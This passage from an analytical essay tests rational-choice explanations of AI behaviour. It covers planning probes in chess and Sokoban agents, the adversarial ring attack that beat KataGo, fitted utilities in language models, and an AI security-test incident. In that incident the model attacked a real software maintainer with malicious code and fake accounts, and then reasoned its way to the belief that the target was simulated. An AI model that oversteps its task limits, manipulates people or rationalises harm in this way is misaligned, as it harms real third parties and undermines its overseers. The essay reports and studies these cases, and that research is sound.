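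The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. The same squares and attention link mattered, though the effects were somewhat smaller, and a probe could read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The network went wrong after the look-ahead. Most forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice, but its late layers increasingly favour safe positions, and in 68% of cases it played a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted the activations just before the final layer to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats, the network found the right move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

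This caution usually helps the network. In a tournament between versions that stopped at different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without the final layer only 1670. The network's mistakes on the forgotten puzzles don't come from what the training rewarded, because when Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on those puzzles, it put 93% of its visits on the right move. The positions had probably never come up in training, so a habit that suits ordinary games carried over to them.

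A researcher who had identified the look-ahead and predicted moves from it alone would therefore have been wrong thousands of times. The claim about the procedure would have been true of part of the network, but another part determined the final move.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Leela's network learnt from a search program, so it may be unsurprising that it picked up something like search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learnt without one. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The agent learnt by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no planning program and no explicit model of the game. Earlier researchers had noticed that it solved more levels if it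 had to wait before moving, as if it were using the time to think.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. Probes that used the agent's activations did much better than probes that used only the picture of the board. When the predictions were drawn as arrows on the grid, they usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

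The paths grew over time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the agent's first path was a short route that was blocked, and a longer one replaced it. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate.

To test whether the agent used these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its pattern for a direction to the activations at the start of the long route. If the agent used these activations as a plan, it should then take the long route and still solve the level.

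| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Same, with random patterns | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns sometimes worked too, so the comparison matters most for boxes at the first layer, where the advantage is smallest; it is large elsewhere. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network. Some of the network's activations store future moves, and its connections encode how each action changes a position, which lets it extend a path one square at a time. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it.

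The theorem about recovering world models from an agent's choices does not show whether the agent stores or uses one. Here researchers have found part of a stored model and seen the network use it to build plans. This supports the claim about states, and to some extent the claim about the procedure, for this agent in this game. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

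### Search written out in words

A language model's written search may not show how it chooses its moves, so probes may still be needed. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) converted models' written reasoning about a game into search trees and tested which parts of the trees best explained the moves. The models wrote out deep lines of play, but a strategy that used only the shallow lines fitted their choices best. Expert human players' choices, by contrast, are driven by deeper look-ahead.

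A model's written reasoning can even be wrong about the board. In an example from *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a model playing three-by-three noughts and crosses faced a board with one nought and six empty squares. It wrote that there were two noughts and one empty square, then chose an optimal move. Anyone predicting the move from that description would have used the wrong position. Written search, like a successful probe, does not by itself show that the search produced the move.

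### The ring that beat KataGo

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A group with no liberties is captured. KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download, and it plays far better than any human. Like Leela, it combines a network with tree search. The optimality model predicts that KataGo will beat a weak opponent.

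Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check what the copy's network would output in any position, but could not read the network's weights. An early version tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this trick and trained the attacker again, and it found a better one. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from the outside and captures the ring.

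The attacker's results depended on how many visits KataGo's search could make before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, while the attacker loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learnt the trick from the attacker's games and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 with a head start of two stones, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

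KataGo's developer, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the forum discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring points. A natural way for it to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals along the stones. If a stone receives a total of three from the east and has one liberty of its own, it passes four to the west. This works for a group with ends, but on a ring the total can keep going round, so that eight liberties become sixteen and a group close to capture looks safe. To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted.

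Wu's best evidence came from editing positions. When he broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. He estimated that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than one natural game in a thousand, so training did little to push the network towards a better method. Like Friedman's billiard player, KataGo owed its skill to practice, and it had had hardly any practice with such rings. Wu was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right. Wang and colleagues also found that a few groups of activations deep in the network responded very differently when a single stone broke the ring, but nobody has traced how the network does the counting.

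### How the defences fared

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with rings of stones. The original attacker soon stopped winning. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. A new attacker won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the attacker's win rate as 27% when KataGo had 65,536 visits, so more search helped KataGo. But another attacker won 56% of games against the stronger May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

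An attacker and a defender then trained against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but at 65,536 visits it lost 42% of its games to the last one. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096. To a human, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to deal with.

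Tseng and colleagues' last experiment tested part of Wu's explanation. They trained a Go program with a transformer in place of the convolutional network, so that information no longer had to travel from neighbour to neighbour. The program still lost 78% of its games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits, so convolution can't be the only cause of the weakness, although the transformer might have learnt a similar faulty count. They suspect the cause is the practice games, in which a program meets only copies of itself and may never have to defend a ring.

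### Whether knowing the procedure would have helped

Someone who knew that KataGo used tree search could still have predicted the wrong winner, and knowing about the search would have made them more confident. The search evaluates most of the positions it reaches with the same network, so if the network rates the ring as safe in all of them, searching more positions mostly repeats the mistake. More search helps once it reaches far enough ahead to include the capture. This would explain why more visits reduced the attacker's win rate only slowly, and why KataGo typically put its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before it lost the ring.

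Knowing the counting method would have been more useful because, if Wu is right, anyone who understood it could have predicted trouble with large rings before seeing a game. Testing could also reveal the trouble. A couple of years before the attack, Wu tried ring positions on other Go networks and found that the networks often misjudged them. An instrumentalist can fairly point out that such tests need no theory of a network's insides, but they cover only the positions that somebody thinks of trying, and they didn't show that a weak player could bring about a ring in almost every game. The attacker learnt to do that from KataGo's outputs alone, through training that used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own.

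From a correct account of how the network counts, researchers could have expected attackers to keep finding new rings until it learnt a different method, and attackers did keep finding them. The account would not have helped predict another attack that Tseng and colleagues found, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no apparent reason. That attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits.

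A defender of rational-choice models could say that KataGo did choose the best move by its own estimates, and that only the estimates were wrong. This is roughly how its search works, so someone who could see the estimates might have predicted its moves quite well, even while it was losing. The mistake was to assume that such a strong player's estimates must be accurate. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the error was mostly in choosing the move. In 97% of them, the network's value output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose. Leela's full engine can recover these moves with enough search, because the search uses the value output and the estimates are good. KataGo's search had only bad estimates to use, and it still lost most of its games with ten million visits per move.

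## Language models that rank outcomes: whether fitted utilities guide behaviour

Unlike a program that plays chess or Go, a language model has no rules defining what it should achieve, and nobody types a list of values into it. Researchers can still ask it to choose between outcomes thousands of times and fit a utility function to the answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 models and concluded that "genuine internal utilities" emerge as models get larger. By their calculation, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. How worrying that is depends on whether the fitted utilities guide what a model does when nobody is asking it to compare lives.

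### Fitting utilities to inconsistent answers

The outcomes were 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each question described two outcomes and asked the model which state of the world it would prefer, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about a sample and used the early answers to pick further pairs of outcomes whose utilities looked close. They usually asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

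The order of the outcomes mattered because a model without a clear preference often gives the same letter in both orders. In such cases GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging over both orders turns this pattern into a 50% preference for each outcome. Mazeika and colleagues think the models express indifference by repeating a letter, and the utilities fitted much better after averaging. But a model that answers "A" whenever nothing else determines its answer would produce the same data, whether or not it has anything we would call indifference.

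If a model picks the kayak over a horse seven times out of ten, we can't describe it by giving each a fixed number and assuming that it always picks the higher. Random utility models solve this by letting the utilities vary from one choice to the next. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues used, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the utility of each outcome is a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The agent picks the outcome with the higher draw, so the probability that it chooses x over y is

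P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the square root is 1, and the model chooses x with probability Φ(1) = 0.84. If both variances are 2, the same difference in means gives only Φ(0.5) = 0.69.

The formula doesn't specify where the randomness comes from, and three accounts of it lead to the same probabilities. Two are the accounts of the diner who couldn't settle on a noodle dish, one with a hidden ranking and one without. In the third, which economists often have in mind, the agent has a definite reason for every choice but the observer can't see it.

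### More coherence in larger models, and in models that reason first

Unlike the twitching robot's utility function, this model could have failed to fit the answers, because it describes each outcome by the same mean and variance whatever the alternative is. If an agent tossed a coin once for each pair and stuck to the result, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, with x over y, y over z and z over x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models also gave more definite answers, and their fitted utilities predicted more of the answers that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

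Mazeika and colleagues also tested models on gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. The gap between the utility of a gamble and the average utility of its results shrank as models got larger, including when the models had to judge the probabilities themselves. For example, "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" had a utility close to the average for the individual candidates. GPT-4o's ranking also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, changed the labels, or put them after long passages about software bugs.

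The figure of ten lives for one comes from similar questions about numbers of people. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives. If two countries both have a = 1 but their values of b differ by 2.3, ten lives in the country with the lower b have the same utility as one life in the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. GPT-4o may deny favouring any nationality when asked directly.

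Coherence depends on more than a model's size. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that they did better when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-4B almost always gambled when the average payout was higher than the sure sum, and almost never otherwise. It would therefore prefer a 10% chance of $100, worth $10 on average, to a certain $5. If a model writes down both averages and compares them, and this text really determines its answer, that would support the claim that it decides by making the calculation.

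The same model's preferences were easy to change. When Tak and colleagues prompted it into a state of fear, it almost never gambled. Adding a pattern for fear to its activations had a milder effect, which grew with the pattern's strength. They described the change with a utility function x^ρ, where x is the amount won. ρ was close to 1 without any emotion and lower with fear. If ρ were 0.5, the certain $5 would have a utility of 2.2 and the gamble an expected utility of only 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the model would take the $5. A utility function fitted to such a model therefore describes the model under a particular prompt.

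### The step to "genuine internal utilities"

Mazeika and colleagues gave the models one outcome at a time and trained a linear probe on their activations to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. In larger models, the probe's utilities predicted the choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the answers. The claim that utilities fit the choices doesn't require this result. An agent could give the same answers using a table with a row for every pair of outcomes, without containing a value for any single outcome.

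But a probe can't show that the network uses what the probe finds. A network trained on a vast amount of human writing will represent the fact that most people would think it terrible if an asteroid hit the Earth. A probe that found this information could predict the model's answers well even if the model had no preference of its own. Ruling this out would take an intervention like the one on the Sokoban agent's plans. Mazeika and colleagues mention editing activations only as a possible method for future work.

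The utilities may also describe a role rather than the network itself. In another experiment, the researchers told one network, Llama 3.3 70B, to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. Without such an instruction, the network's ranking may describe another role, the helpful assistant. That role may still deserve the most attention, because most people use the model in that role.

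The remaining evidence comes from open-ended questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions. However, a model that says which painting it would save is still stating which outcome it prefers, so this test is similar to the one used to fit the utilities.

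They also trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to give the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its free answers matched the outcome with the highest fitted utility 36.6% of the time before the training and 30.0% afterwards. The researchers say the training mostly preserved the link between utilities and decisions, but that link was already weak in this model.

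### Offering a model what it prefers

If a ranking works like a person's desires, it should affect what a model does to bring an outcome about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the earlier procedure with four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people from various countries, saving animals, and enacting policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome. The rankings were sensible in one obvious respect, since saving more members of a group nearly always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

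They then had the models write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in the outcome. One outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. DeepSeek, for example, ranked saving 60 people from Kenya near the top and saving one person from Russia near the bottom. Three other language models, which did not see the promise, compared the two entries in both orders and could declare a tie.

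Of 8,400 such comparisons, 3,865 had a winner. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of those, which is too close to half to distinguish from chance. Zhou and Ackerman also compared other pairs of prompts in the same way.

| Comparison | Wins for the first prompt, leaving out ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Told to try hard or not told | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
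| Told it is "world-class" or told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The instruction to try hard clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, while the preferred outcome didn't clearly improve it in any. The preferred outcome came closest to having an effect on grant abstracts, where it won 53.8% of the time, but it won 47.9% of the time on translations.

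### What the null result can and cannot show

Zhou and Ackerman checked several mundane explanations for this result. The judges could detect better work and the models could produce it, since entries written after an instruction to try hard beat entries from the ordinary prompt. Entries written for a preferred outcome did no better than those from the ordinary prompt, winning 48.6% of the time. Larger gaps in utility between the two outcomes didn't lead to more wins. Letting the models reason before they wrote made no difference on the essays, the only task where the researchers tried it. They also found no reliable benefit from preferred outcomes on other tasks, including a programming test where models solved 57.7% of problems for a preferred outcome, 59.5% for a less preferred one and 57.3% with no incentive.

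The interval still allows for a small effect. The true figure could be as high as 53.6% in comparisons that had a winner, and the effect on a typical piece of work would be smaller because more than half of all comparisons were ties. The experiment rules out a large average effect on these tasks in these models. Zhou and Ackerman could not afford to test the strongest models, and they accept that preferences might matter in other settings.

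The absence of an effect is harder to interpret as evidence about preferences. A person who very much wants a charity to get some money might write no better when a donation depends on it, because she always does her best or because she doubts that the sponsor will pay. The first explanation doesn't fit the models, which did better work when told to, but the second might. A model could treat the sponsor as part of a writing exercise and have no reason to expect that anyone will be saved. So the experiment tests three assumptions together: that the model has the preference, believes the offer, and adjusts its effort to what is at stake.

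The models did worse work for harmful outcomes than for no outcome at all, so they don't simply ignore what they are working for. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and the wording may have triggered a trained reluctance. The result could equally reflect a preference that guides behaviour, which the main test may have missed because most of its low-ranked outcomes were still good, such as saving one person instead of a thousand. But the policies included some that nearly all the models ranked very low, such as a national ban on abortion, and larger gaps in utility didn't predict more wins among the policies either.

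The utilities predict the model's choices on the "A" or "B" questions well, and this result doesn't cast doubt on that. It does count against the idea that the ranking works like a desire that influences whatever the model does. A network might still have internal states that work as preferences when somebody asks it to compare outcomes but have no influence when it writes an essay. An observer who knew only that the utilities fitted the answers could not have told these possibilities apart, and might have expected better essays.

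Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences which look misaligned are not necessarily a safety concern. This is fair for a model that writes or translates, but less reassuring for one that divides aid between countries, because that task is much closer to the original questions. The results of Slama and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, fit this distinction. Zhou and Ackerman report that the models in that study gave donation advice and refused requests in line with their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

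### Prices that no single utility function reproduces

Developers also use language models to estimate what a particular person wants. They give the model a description of the person's tastes, ask it for numbers, and fit a utility function to them, which another program uses to choose a flight or a hotel. This works only if the numbers are consistent with each other, which Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*.

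Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $300 for a room with a sea view and $240 for one without. The hotel charges $250 and $200, so the rooms are worth $50 and $40 more to her than they cost. She should therefore be indifferent between the two rooms if the price of the one without a view falls by $10. If the model instead estimates that the price would have to fall by $35, no pair of dollar values for the rooms fits all three estimates.

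Ford and colleagues put 300 questions of these two kinds to each of six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and asked every question 15 times to average out random variation. They divided the questions into nine groups, covering three travellers or tenants in each of three markets (flights, hotels and apartments). For five of the models, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that a single utility function explained the answers in all nine groups, and for Qwen 3.6 27B it did so in four. The best-fitting values typically missed the average answers by 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. In 2% to 13% of the comparisons, depending on the model, the model clearly favoured one offer when asked about the two together and the other when asked about each separately.

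The test assumes that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price. That might not hold for a traveller on a tight budget, because $50 matters more to her when she has little money left. People also give inconsistent answers about prices, and Ford and colleagues did not test any people for comparison. Because the models were estimating somebody else's preferences, their failure doesn't directly contradict the rankings that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

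It does show that answers to "A" or "B" questions can rank all the rooms consistently even when the amounts are inconsistent with one another. A program that stored one dollar value for each room and used it to answer both kinds of question would have passed. These models probably answer the two kinds in different ways, so a utility function fitted to one kind of answer may not predict the other.

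### Recovering the cost of a wrong diagnosis

A rational-choice model needs beliefs as well as a ranking of outcomes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues measured both for medical decisions in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (May 2026). They gave language models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes, or one of the conditions behind a child's fever or a baby's crying. The models could diagnose the illness, rule it out, or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked them for the probability that the patient had the illness.

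Three penalties represent the model's preferences: one for a false alarm, one for a missed illness and one for deferring. If p is the probability of illness, the expected penalty for diagnosing it is (1 − p) times the false-alarm penalty, and the expected penalty for ruling it out is p times the missed-illness penalty. Suppose the penalties are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. For a patient with a 30% chance of being ill, the expected penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing the illness and 1.2 for ruling it out, so the best choice is to defer.

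With these penalties, a perfectly consistent model rules the illness out when its probability is below 12.5%, defers between 12.5% and 50%, and diagnoses it above 50%. An observer who sees only where the model switches can infer the relative sizes of the penalties. At 50%, deferring is as good as diagnosing, so it must be half as bad as a false alarm. At 12.5%, deferring is as good as ruling the illness out, so it must be an eighth as bad as a missed illness. A missed illness is therefore four times as bad as a false alarm. This is Ramsey's method again, with the model's stated probabilities in place of the warehouse robot's sensor.

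Real models don't switch between actions so sharply, so Yamin and colleagues used another random utility model, the logit, in which the probability of each action is proportional to exp(−expected cost). For the patient above, the model would defer 43% of the time, diagnose the illness 35% and rule it out 21%. If all three costs were ten times as large, it would defer 88% of the time. The overall size of the costs thus reflects how consistently the model chooses, and only their ratios show how it weighs one error against another.

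### Decisions, stated costs and reported costs

Yamin and colleagues then checked how often a model's decision was the best one given the fitted costs and the model's stated probability. They also asked the models which costs they would use and checked the decisions against those. For the middle column below, the researchers included the same model's earlier probability in the decision prompt and fitted the costs again.

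| Model | Decisions that match the fitted costs | The same, with the model's own probability in the prompt | Decisions that match the costs the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 41.2% |

The figures in the first column are respectable, but some may be easier to reach than they look. In some tests, models deferred almost every time. A deferral cost near zero fits such a model's behaviour very well, but so would the rule "it always defers", which doesn't refer to beliefs or costs.

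The models were poor at reporting how they weighed different errors. The weightings that GPT-5 reported with minimal reasoning matched its decisions less than a third of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among the three possible actions. All the models rated a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. Asking about a particular patient instead of patients in general didn't reliably help. A hospital that wants to know how a model weighs these errors would do better to analyse the model's decisions than to ask it.

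The middle column is the most informative about how the models decide. GPT-5 with high reasoning had produced the probability itself, so including it in the prompt added no information that the model couldn't have worked out. Yet the share of its decisions that fitted the pattern rose from about three quarters to all. The model apparently applied a consistent cut-off when the prompt included the probability. Otherwise it was probably relying at least partly on something else, even though it could state a probability when asked. The probability it states is therefore a doubtful guide to the belief, if any, that it acts on when it sees only the patient's notes.

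### Changing a belief without changing the costs

The calculating robot in the warehouse stores its sensor reading separately from its values. A better sensor changes only the reading, so we can predict how it will change the robot's choices before anyone installs it. Yamin and colleagues tested whether separating beliefs from costs allows similar predictions about language models.

First, they told the models which costs to use. To predict how much this would reduce the total cost of errors, they assumed that the costs changed as instructed and that the stated probabilities stayed the same. The predicted and actual reductions had a correlation of 0.56, so the split was of some use. The models usually moved towards the costs in the prompt, but many stopped short or went too far, and some moved the wrong way. When the researchers instead based the predictions on costs fitted to the new decisions,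 the correlation rose to 0.91. The split therefore describes the change well, but this second calculation could not have been used as a forecast because it requires the decisions it is supposed to predict.

Next, they kept the costs the same and told the models the true probability of illness for each patient. This time the correlation between the predicted and actual reductions was −0.26, so larger predicted reductions went with slightly smaller actual ones. The prediction failed because giving the models a probability also changed how they weighed the options. The models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen.

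In the example above, a patient with a 40% chance of being ill falls in the range where the model defers. Suppose that seeing this figure in the prompt also raises the cost of deferring from 0.5 to 0.8. A diagnosis now has the lowest expected cost, 0.6, so the model makes it. Someone who assumed the figure would change only the model's belief would have predicted another deferral. When Yamin and colleagues also allowed for the change in costs, the correlation was 0.75, but this adjustment again used the new decisions.

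In the simplest version of the claim about states, one part of the model works as a belief, another works as a preference, and new evidence changes only the belief. These results count against that version for the models in the study, but not decisively, because a sentence in a prompt is a crude way to change a belief and can affect many other things in the network. Yamin and colleagues say that their method describes what the models do, not the mechanism behind it. But the same problem arises for someone who wants only predictions, because the fitted costs and stated probabilities described most decisions under the original prompt but predicted the effect of better information incorrectly.

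### From questionnaires to games

In October 2026, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts asked in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* whether preferences carry over to situations where a choice also affects another player. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B fifteen sets of one-off choices that economists and psychologists use to measure preferences, such as dividing money with somebody else or paying for an environmental benefit. Each model also played three games with a scripted partner whose rule the model knew.

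Apart from a scaling factor, the utility function was the same throughout:

U = θm[(1 − θa)X + θaY] − θeq|X − Y| + θenv E,

where X is the model's own earnings, Y the partner's and E the effect on the environment. The weights θm, θeq and θenv say how much money, inequality and the environment matter, and θa is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner's earnings.

In one of the games, each player gets ten tokens a round and can put some of them into a common project. Suppose every token in the project returns 0.6 tokens to each player, and ignore inequality and the environment. A player who contributes a token loses 0.4 and the partner gains 0.6, so contributing is worth it if 0.6θa is greater than 0.4(1 − θa), or θa is above 0.4.

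In the one-off choices, θa was about one half for all three models, so in this example they would contribute. In every game it was close to zero, so they would keep their tokens. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games. Even in final rounds, with no later rounds to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the preferences from the one-off choices predicted. Perhaps they were less generous because their partner followed a script, though the study wasn't designed to test that.

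A low contribution can come from poor planning as well as selfishness. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the preferences together with several imperfections, including looking only one round ahead, repeating the last action and sometimes choosing at random. They caution that a model may fit this description without calculating any of the values in it. A description fitted to one game still predicted play in the others with some success. But it included the imperfections as well as the preferences, so habits that persist across games could account for part of that success.

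Telling a model what to value worked better, but not equally well in every task. For models told to care only about the environment, the weight on the environment should have been 1. On average it was 0.95 in the one-off choices, 0.88 in the game with the common project and 0.99 in a game about preventing a shared loss. In a third game, where both players draw on a resource that can run out, it was only 0.42. Taking less can both protect the resource and raise a player's own earnings, so the low figure may partly reflect how hard it is to tell the two motives apart.

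## An attack during a security test: checking explanations of an AI agent's motives

Two motives can be as hard to tell apart in a real incident as in a game. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the cyber skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm.

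Mythos 5's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. The model referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI's researchers still weren't sure how far the model had believed they were.

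### What the innocent explanation predicts

The obvious explanation combines an acceptable desire with a false belief. Mythos 5 wanted the flag and would have preferred not to hurt anyone, but it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. We can write this as a simple rational-choice model. Let g be the value of the progress the attack would bring, h the cost of harming a real person, and p the probability the agent gives to the target being real. The agent attacks if

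g > p × h.

If g is 1 and h is 10, the agent attacks whenever p is below 0.1. It would attack if it thought there was a 5% chance that the target was real, but not if it thought the chance was 95%. Telling the agent that the target is real should therefore lower the attack rate, provided that the agent believes this and h is larger than g.

A language model's next action depends on the text it is given, so investigators can come close to rerunning the moment before an attack with different information, which they can't do with a human suspect.

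### Replaying the attack

On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from a summary made just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They first replaced misleading words, for example changing "personas" to "people". Then they added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would affect real people. The model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a program with no internet access made up realistic responses to its actions. The researchers ran 25 replays with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16.

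Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, meaning that it prepared, attempted or completed a harmful action.

The researchers also gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the attack. With about four or more clarifications, it usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person and was out of scope. So it could draw the right conclusion from the summary when asked, but it still attacked when working on the task.

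In a further test, they added a section to the summary that again described the maintainer as a real outsider and also told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 continued the attack in only three of 25 replays, whereas information about harm alone had not changed its behaviour. Three is still worrying after such a plain instruction, but the drop shows that the model could take in new text in the summary and act on it.

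### Disbelief, and beliefs that suit the plan

Mythos 5 may not have believed the clarifications while it was working. Security exercises often contain fictional elements, and the replays were in fact simulated. However, only 9% of the replays include writing in which the model considered whether its tools' responses were simulated.

Mythos 5 did often say that the maintainer was simulated, but for poor reasons. It inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the only route it had found must be the intended one. It took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument from the models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion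 that the maintainer was simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues then repeated the replays' questions after every turn. The longer Mythos 5 had spent on the attack, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. The evidence it had seen in the meantime didn't justify this. In 18 of 25 replays, another model, Claude Opus 5, judged that the new evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that the evidence supported a link in only one replay. The researchers describe the change in Mythos 5's answers as "motivated reasoning", probably in the service of completing the task.

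This is a problem for the simple model, in which evidence determines p, and p helps to determine the choice. If the agent instead adopts whatever value of p makes its plan acceptable, giving it more evidence won't change what it does. The claim about states requires beliefs to cause choices, but here the choice may partly cause the belief. The replays don't prove this, because the researchers measured what the model said about the maintainer and did not manipulate a belief inside the network.

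### Other readings of the gap

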